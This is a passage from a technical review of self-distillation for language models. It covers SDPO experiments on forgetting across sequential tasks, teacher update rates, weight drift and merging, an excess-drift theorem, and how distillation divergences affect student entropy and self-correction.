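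Sampling new answers from the current model would leave nothing to pull it back, because the expected gradient would be zero wherever the model had drifted. Fresh sampling protected older abilities when a checker or a reward was used to select among the answers, but it doesn't protect against this random drift.

Adam increases the effect of gradient noise because its rescaling turns even pure noise into steps of ordinary size. If a weight's gradients are independent noise from step to step, T steps at learning rate η move it by roughly η√T. For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5, that is about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for a steady gradient.

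On-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the model avoids this problem. In Lu's implementation, the training signal for each sampled token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. When the two models are identical, the signal is exactly zero for any token the student samples. If the student drifts, the signal moves it back toward the teacher.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, described earlier, trained models on their own replies as a control and found little or no damage. The control used LoRA and Alpaca prompts, while Lu used Tulu 3 prompts and a learning rate chosen for teaching a model new documents. With only 200 problems per benchmark, the control could also have missed a modest drop in scores. LoRA may have limited the damage, although it did not preserve IFEval scores when Lu used it to train on company documents.

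### A teacher's target at every token

A model learns nothing new from its own unedited samples. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, is a form of on-policy self-distillation that adds information by giving feedback or a correct solution to the copy of the model that acts as teacher. The teacher then sets a target at every token of the student's attempt.

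*Denser ≠ Better* tests whether this dense feedback suits a model that must learn several tasks without forgetting old ones. The teacher was given a correct solution from an earlier attempt. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an average of the KL divergences from the student's and teacher's distributions to a mixture of the two. The main student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes a long block of reasoning before its visible answer. Unless stated otherwise, the SDPO loss applied only to the visible answer.

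These results are from training on maths alone and show average accuracy over eight attempts. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles. The fast-moving teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's current weights at every step.

| Training on maths | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 81.6 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 76.8 | 62.8 | 80.8 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4 | 84.3 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
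| SDPO, fast-moving teacher | 34.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 | 73.7 |

With a frozen teacher, SDPO gained about twice as much on AIME as GRPO did, but lost 4 points on GPQA and 7 on ZebraLogic. GPQA scores also fell after SDPO training on science, tool use or coding. Scores mostly improved on tests that closely resembled the training data and on those that resembled it least, while the clearest losses were on tests in between. The researchers suggest that these intermediate tests share enough with the new task to be affected by its updates but not enough to benefit. This is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only ten benchmarks.

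They then trained the model on maths, science, tool use and coding in that order. The scores after the fourth task were:

| Method | Maths (AIME) | Science | Tool use | Coding | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 61.6 |
| GRPO | 57.3 | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.7 | 69.9 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher | 34.4 | 70.7 | 9.9 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| SDPO, frozen teacher, reasoning included | 14.2 | 68.7 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 42.8 |
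| SDPO, fast-moving teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the frozen teacher, the AIME score fell from 56.4% after the first task to 49.3%, 41.1% and finally 34.4%, which erased nearly all of the gain. Training on tool use lowered the tool-use score from 48.5% to 37.4%, although the same method raised it to 55.5% when tool use was the only task. The earlier stages had therefore left the model less able to learn from this kind of training, as well as more prone to forgetting.

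In the run with the fast-moving teacher, the student collapsed during the third stage and wrote "\boxed" over and over. This command marks a final answer in the maths and science tasks, but the tool-use task requires a different format. The researchers describe a loop in which the student writes the command because it learned to do so earlier, the teacher assigns it some probability because the teacher is derived from the student, and the next update makes the student more likely to write it again.

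The failure was milder when the third task was coding. The model scored 74.5% on science and 17.1% on AIME, but only 0.7% on tool use. Leaving a random 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after three tasks from almost zero to 23.5, which was still too low to make the method usable.

The failures also occurred in a model without a thinking block. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score fell from 51.6 to 34.9 after SDPO on maths alone, and to 11.6 after three tasks, while GRPO raised it to 71.8. An SFT run ended with zero on every test, but a failure that complete suggests unsuitable settings, so it is weak evidence about SFT in general.

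### How fast the teacher should change

In these experiments, the teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's:

teacher ← (1 − α) × teacher + α × student.

The teacher stays frozen when α = 0. After 50 steps, its original weights still make up 78% of the average at α = 0.5%, but only 8% at α = 5%. AIME scores after maths training were 56.4% with a frozen teacher, 57.9% at α = 0.5%, 56.0% at 1%, 52.7% at 2% and 34.4% at 5%.

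A fast-moving teacher has more recent weights than a frozen one, and its targets change at every step. To separate these two differences, the researchers updated the teacher only once every ten steps and froze it in between. Updating by 5% at every step replaces 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the teacher over ten steps, so they compared that run with one that made a single 40% update every ten steps. They also tried replacing the teacher completely every ten steps.

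| Teacher during maths training | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 67.4 |
| Frozen throughout | 56.4 | 71.9 |
| Replaced every ten steps | 57.5 | 72.9 |
| 5% update every step | 34.4 | 65.3 |
| 40% update every ten steps | 55.0 | 71.8 |

The last two teachers incorporate the student's changes at the same overall rate, yet their students differ by more than 20 points on AIME. The damage therefore came from constantly changing the teacher, not from giving it recent weights. The one-point advantage of full replacement over a frozen teacher is too small to mean much.

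Updating the teacher at a rate of 5% isn't always harmful. After training on science alone, the student with the 5% teacher scored 72.3% on the science test, compared with 69.5% for the student with the frozen teacher. No single rate was best for every kind of task.

### Drift in the weights, and how to reverse some of it

The researchers compared how much each method changed the singular values and rotated the principal directions of the weight matrices. SDPO with reasoning included in the loss changed the weights most, followed by SDPO with the fast-moving teacher, SDPO with the frozen teacher and GRPO. With GRPO, each matrix's dominant entries before and after training overlapped by about 99.9%.

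The gap between SDPO and GRPO is hard to interpret because SDPO used a learning rate of 1e-5 and GRPO used 1e-6, a difference that alone could cause more drift and forgetting. Comparisons among the SDPO variants are better evidence, since they shared a learning rate. Their ranking by drift only partly matches their ranking by final average score after four tasks. The variant with the fast-moving teacher collapsed, although its weights had moved less than those of the variant that included reasoning.

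Moving the weights part of the way back to their original values recovers some of what the model lost. The researchers took the maths model that had learned from a frozen teacher and averaged its weights with the original model's, which halves the change from training. They also tried keeping only the 16 largest singular components of each matrix's change, again at half size.

| Weights | AIME | GPQA | ZebraLogic | Average of ten tests |
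|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 |
| After SDPO | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 64.3 |
| Halfway between the two | 51.7 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| Half of the 16 largest components | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 64.1 |

Applying half of the weight change kept about 80% of the AIME gain and removed most of the GPQA loss. Merging needs no further training, but it only shifts the balance between maths and other tasks. The overall average hardly changed, and GRPO's average was slightly higher at 64.5.

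### The excess-drift theorem

The paper also proves that SDPO's targets generally require more drift than success alone does. Fix a prompt, and let P₀ be the original model's distribution over whole answers. Let T be the distribution that results from following the teacher's target at every token, and let Q be the distribution closest to P₀ that succeeds as often as T. As before, this closest distribution keeps the original proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones. Then

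D(T ‖ P₀) − D(Q ‖ P₀) = D(T ‖ Q).

The proof uses the fact that the ratio Q/P₀ has one value for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones. Since T and Q succeed equally often, the average of log(Q/P₀) is the same under both, so D(T ‖ P₀) − D(Q ‖ P₀) = D(T ‖ Q). This difference is zero only if the teacher's target agrees with Q's next-token distribution at every prefix the teacher might reach.

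Suppose a model solves a problem by method A a quarter of the time, solves it by method B a quarter of the time, and fails half the time. A teacher that has seen a solution by method A might use A with probability 0.72 and B with probability 0.18, and fail with probability 0.10. Of the distributions with the teacher's success rate, the closest to the original model uses each method with probability 0.45. Reaching it takes 0.37 nats of drift, while matching the teacher takes 0.54. The extra 0.17 nats come from favouring A over B, which does not raise the success rate.

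The theorem assumes that the student matches the teacher's target exactly, that the original model gives every possible answer some probability, and that the success rate is neither 0 nor 1. It compares SDPO with an ideal that GRPO may not reach either. The proof doesn't cover the step from drift to forgetting, which relies on the KL law.

### Reasoning that loses its doubts

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" before they go back and fix a mistake. A teacher that can see the solution has little need to do this. *What are the problems with self-distillation?* (2026), a blog post, describes experiments by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues on how this affects a student. When training copies the teacher's confidence, the student also stops checking, even though it doesn't have the solution at test time.

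According to the post, SDPO with full solutions lowered the AIME 2024 accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by about 40% relative to the original. The model's count of words such as "wait" fell by 60.8, while GRPO raised it by 28.5. Kim and colleagues measure the strength of the extra information c by how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer y to a problem x:

I(y; c | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c),

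where H is entropy. Full solutions did more harm than solutions without their reasoning, which reveal less. A moving teacher made the loss of doubt worse, because each new teacher inherited the confidence of the last student. SDPO still worked well on narrow sets of problems, such as six types of chemistry question, where the model rarely needs to reconsider.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic result. In tests of five Qwen3 and OLMo models on three competition-maths benchmarks, accuracy over 16 attempts per problem fell by up to 17% relative to the starting model. The researchers found that training discouraged self-correction and left fewer points where the reasoning could branch.

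Training on long reasoning can lower accuracy even when the student doesn't become more certain. In *Denser ≠ Better*, including the reasoning in the loss cut the AIME score after maths training from 56.4% to 38.1%, even though the student's answers became longer and its predictions less certain. The researchers suggest that many tokens in long reasoning hardly affect whether the answer is right, so copying them passes on habits and noise. On short tool-use tasks, including the reasoning raised the score on a related benchmark from 76.0% to 80.6%.

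### When a few tokens dominate

Tokens can contribute unequally to a loss that covers all of them. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the two copies differed most on connecting and stylistic words, so these words can supply much of the update. For example, if a 1,000-token answer had a divergence of 1.5 at each of 20 connecting words and 0.01 at every other token, those 20 words would be 2% of the text but account for about three quarters of the loss.

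When Qiu and Agarwal reimplemented the method, they limited this by capping each vocabulary entry's contribution at 0.05 before summing them. The cap applies to differences in substance as well as style. In the apple problem, if the teacher gives 42 a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.05, its contribution is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.6, far above the cap. If the cap is a plain minimum, a contribution above it has no gradient, so the student learns nothing from that correction. Masking unlikely tokens in SFT has the same weakness.

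### Teachers that follow the student's mistakes

Even a teacher with the reference solution in its prompt can start to predict the student's errors. *Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean example in which the student repeatedly writes that a dodecagon has 10 sides. The first two times, the teacher's most likely next digit would correct the number to 12. The third time, at token 314, the teacher also predicts 10.

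In one experiment, the teacher had to continue from longer and longer openings of the student's answers to problems that the student got wrong and the teacher got right. The longer the opening, the less often the teacher reached the right answer. Its probabilities also moved closer to the student's, and this happened earlier in languages with less training data. A teacher's guidance can therefore be unstable even when its weights are frozen, as they were here.

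Their remedy stops the supervision before the teacher starts giving high probability to whatever the student writes. For each opening portion of the student's answer, they compute the geometric mean of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the student's tokens. Once this mean stays above a threshold for several tokens in a row, they cut the answer there. They discard the example if the teacher can't reach the right answer from the cut. On difficult maths problems in ten languages, this method beat the best competing one by 1.7, 1.1 and 2.6 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

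The same problem occurs with a separate teacher. In an example from Lu, Qwen3-4B treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. A much larger teacher, which solves the problem itself, penalizes the phrases that led the student to its error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *ADWIN* that an external teacher's predictions grew less certain later in the student's answers, and that the student increasingly chose tokens outside the teacher's top few. They trained on only the openings of answers, up to 2,048 tokens, although full answers could run to 8,192. This gave an average score of 60.9 on maths and programming, compared with 59.3 for training on full answers, and used less than a third of the computation. The teacher's guidance late in an answer therefore added little in their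 tests, which did not measure forgetting.

Access to a solution may not help the teacher choose the next step. Qiu and Agarwal compared the continuations that the student and the teacher favoured just after a verified error. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 73.7% of completions were correct after the student's choice and 74.3% after the teacher's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80.5% and 79.3%. Only the smallest model did clearly better with the teacher's choice.

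### Separating the sampling from the loss

Many of these methods change both the source of the training text and the divergence they minimize. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) varied the two separately in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* and measured the student's entropy.

They prove that forward KL leaves a student less certain than its teacher. Imagine multiplying all the weights in the model's last layer by 1 + ε, which scales every logit z_v by the same factor. At a minimum of the loss, a tiny change of this kind can't improve anything, so Σ(p_v − t_v)z_v must average to zero, where p is the student's distribution and t is the teacher's. At any one prefix, log p_v differs from z_v only by a constant. The student's entropy, −Σ p_v log p_v, therefore equals its cross-entropy loss, −Σ t_v log p_v, on average. Since that loss is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL divergence,

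H(student) = H(teacher) + D(teacher ‖ student).

The averages are over the training prefixes. A student that can't match its teacher ends up less certain than the teacher. The same rule applies to SFT, where the "teacher" is whatever process produced the text. The entropy of OLMo 2 models closely matched their loss on the data they had last trained on. The rule doesn't hold for reverse KL, which usually makes the student more certain than its teacher.

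One experiment tested the effect of sampling by distilling larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on maths problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Training on the student's own text rather than the teacher's raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as that of the choice of divergence. On-policy distillation therefore tends to narrow a model's answers because people usually pair it with reverse KL, not because the student writes the text.

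Self-distillation also pushes the model towards certainty, because a teacher that has seen the solution is more certain. OLMo 3 7B Instruct's entropy collapsed on chemistry questions when SDPO used reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the current student. Training stayed stable with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, and it behaved much as it did with a frozen teacher.

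The same 5% rate ruined maths training in *Denser ≠ Better*, but both groups found it workable on science questions, so the subject seems to matter more than the rate. The failures also look different, because entropy rose late in training in the maths runs with fast-moving teachers, so too much certainty can't have been the immediate cause. Zucchet and Linderman ran each setting once. They tracked entropy and accuracy on the trained task, so their results don't show whether the stable runs preserved older abilities.

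### Why self-distillation worked elsewhere

Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach one model three skills in sequence, and it kept the earlier ones. Their experiments differ from the failures above in several ways:

| Condition | Shenfeld and colleagues | *Denser ≠ Better* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A slowly moving average | Frozen, or moving by up to 5% per step |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, without a thinking block | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with answers of up to 14,336 tokens |
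| Extra information | An expert's demonstration | A correct solution from an earlier attempt |
| Divergence | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
| Tasks in sequence | Three | Four |

Teacher stability has the strongest evidence, because changing only the update schedule fixed the maths run. But a stable teacher isn't enough by itself, since tool use fell to 9.9% with a frozen teacher.

The length of the reasoning also matters, but a thinking model can sometimes learn without deteriorating. Shenfeld and colleagues improved OLMo 3 7B Think on medical questions, and its answers became only a little shorter. That training covered a single narrow subject, a setting in which Kim and colleagues also found that self-distillation works. A model can also deteriorate without a thinking block, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct did.

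The effect of the kind of extra information is harder to judge. A model's own correct solution should be closer to its usual writing than an expert's demonstration, which makes the failures with SDPO more surprising. But a complete solution to a maths problem leaves the teacher almost nothing to work out, while a demonstration of a tool call mainly shows what a good response looks like. Training on more tasks made the damage worse, but scores on GPQA and ZebraLogic had already fallen after training on maths alone.

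The learning rate could also explain part of the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues found that self-distillation can lower scores on older abilities by several points when researchers tune its settings only for the new task. *Denser ≠ Better* took its learning rates from the original SDPO work, which was not designed to preserve old skills across a sequence of tasks. Running SDPO on the four tasks at GRPO's rate of 1e-6, for enough steps to learn as much, would show how much of the forgetting comes from the method itself.
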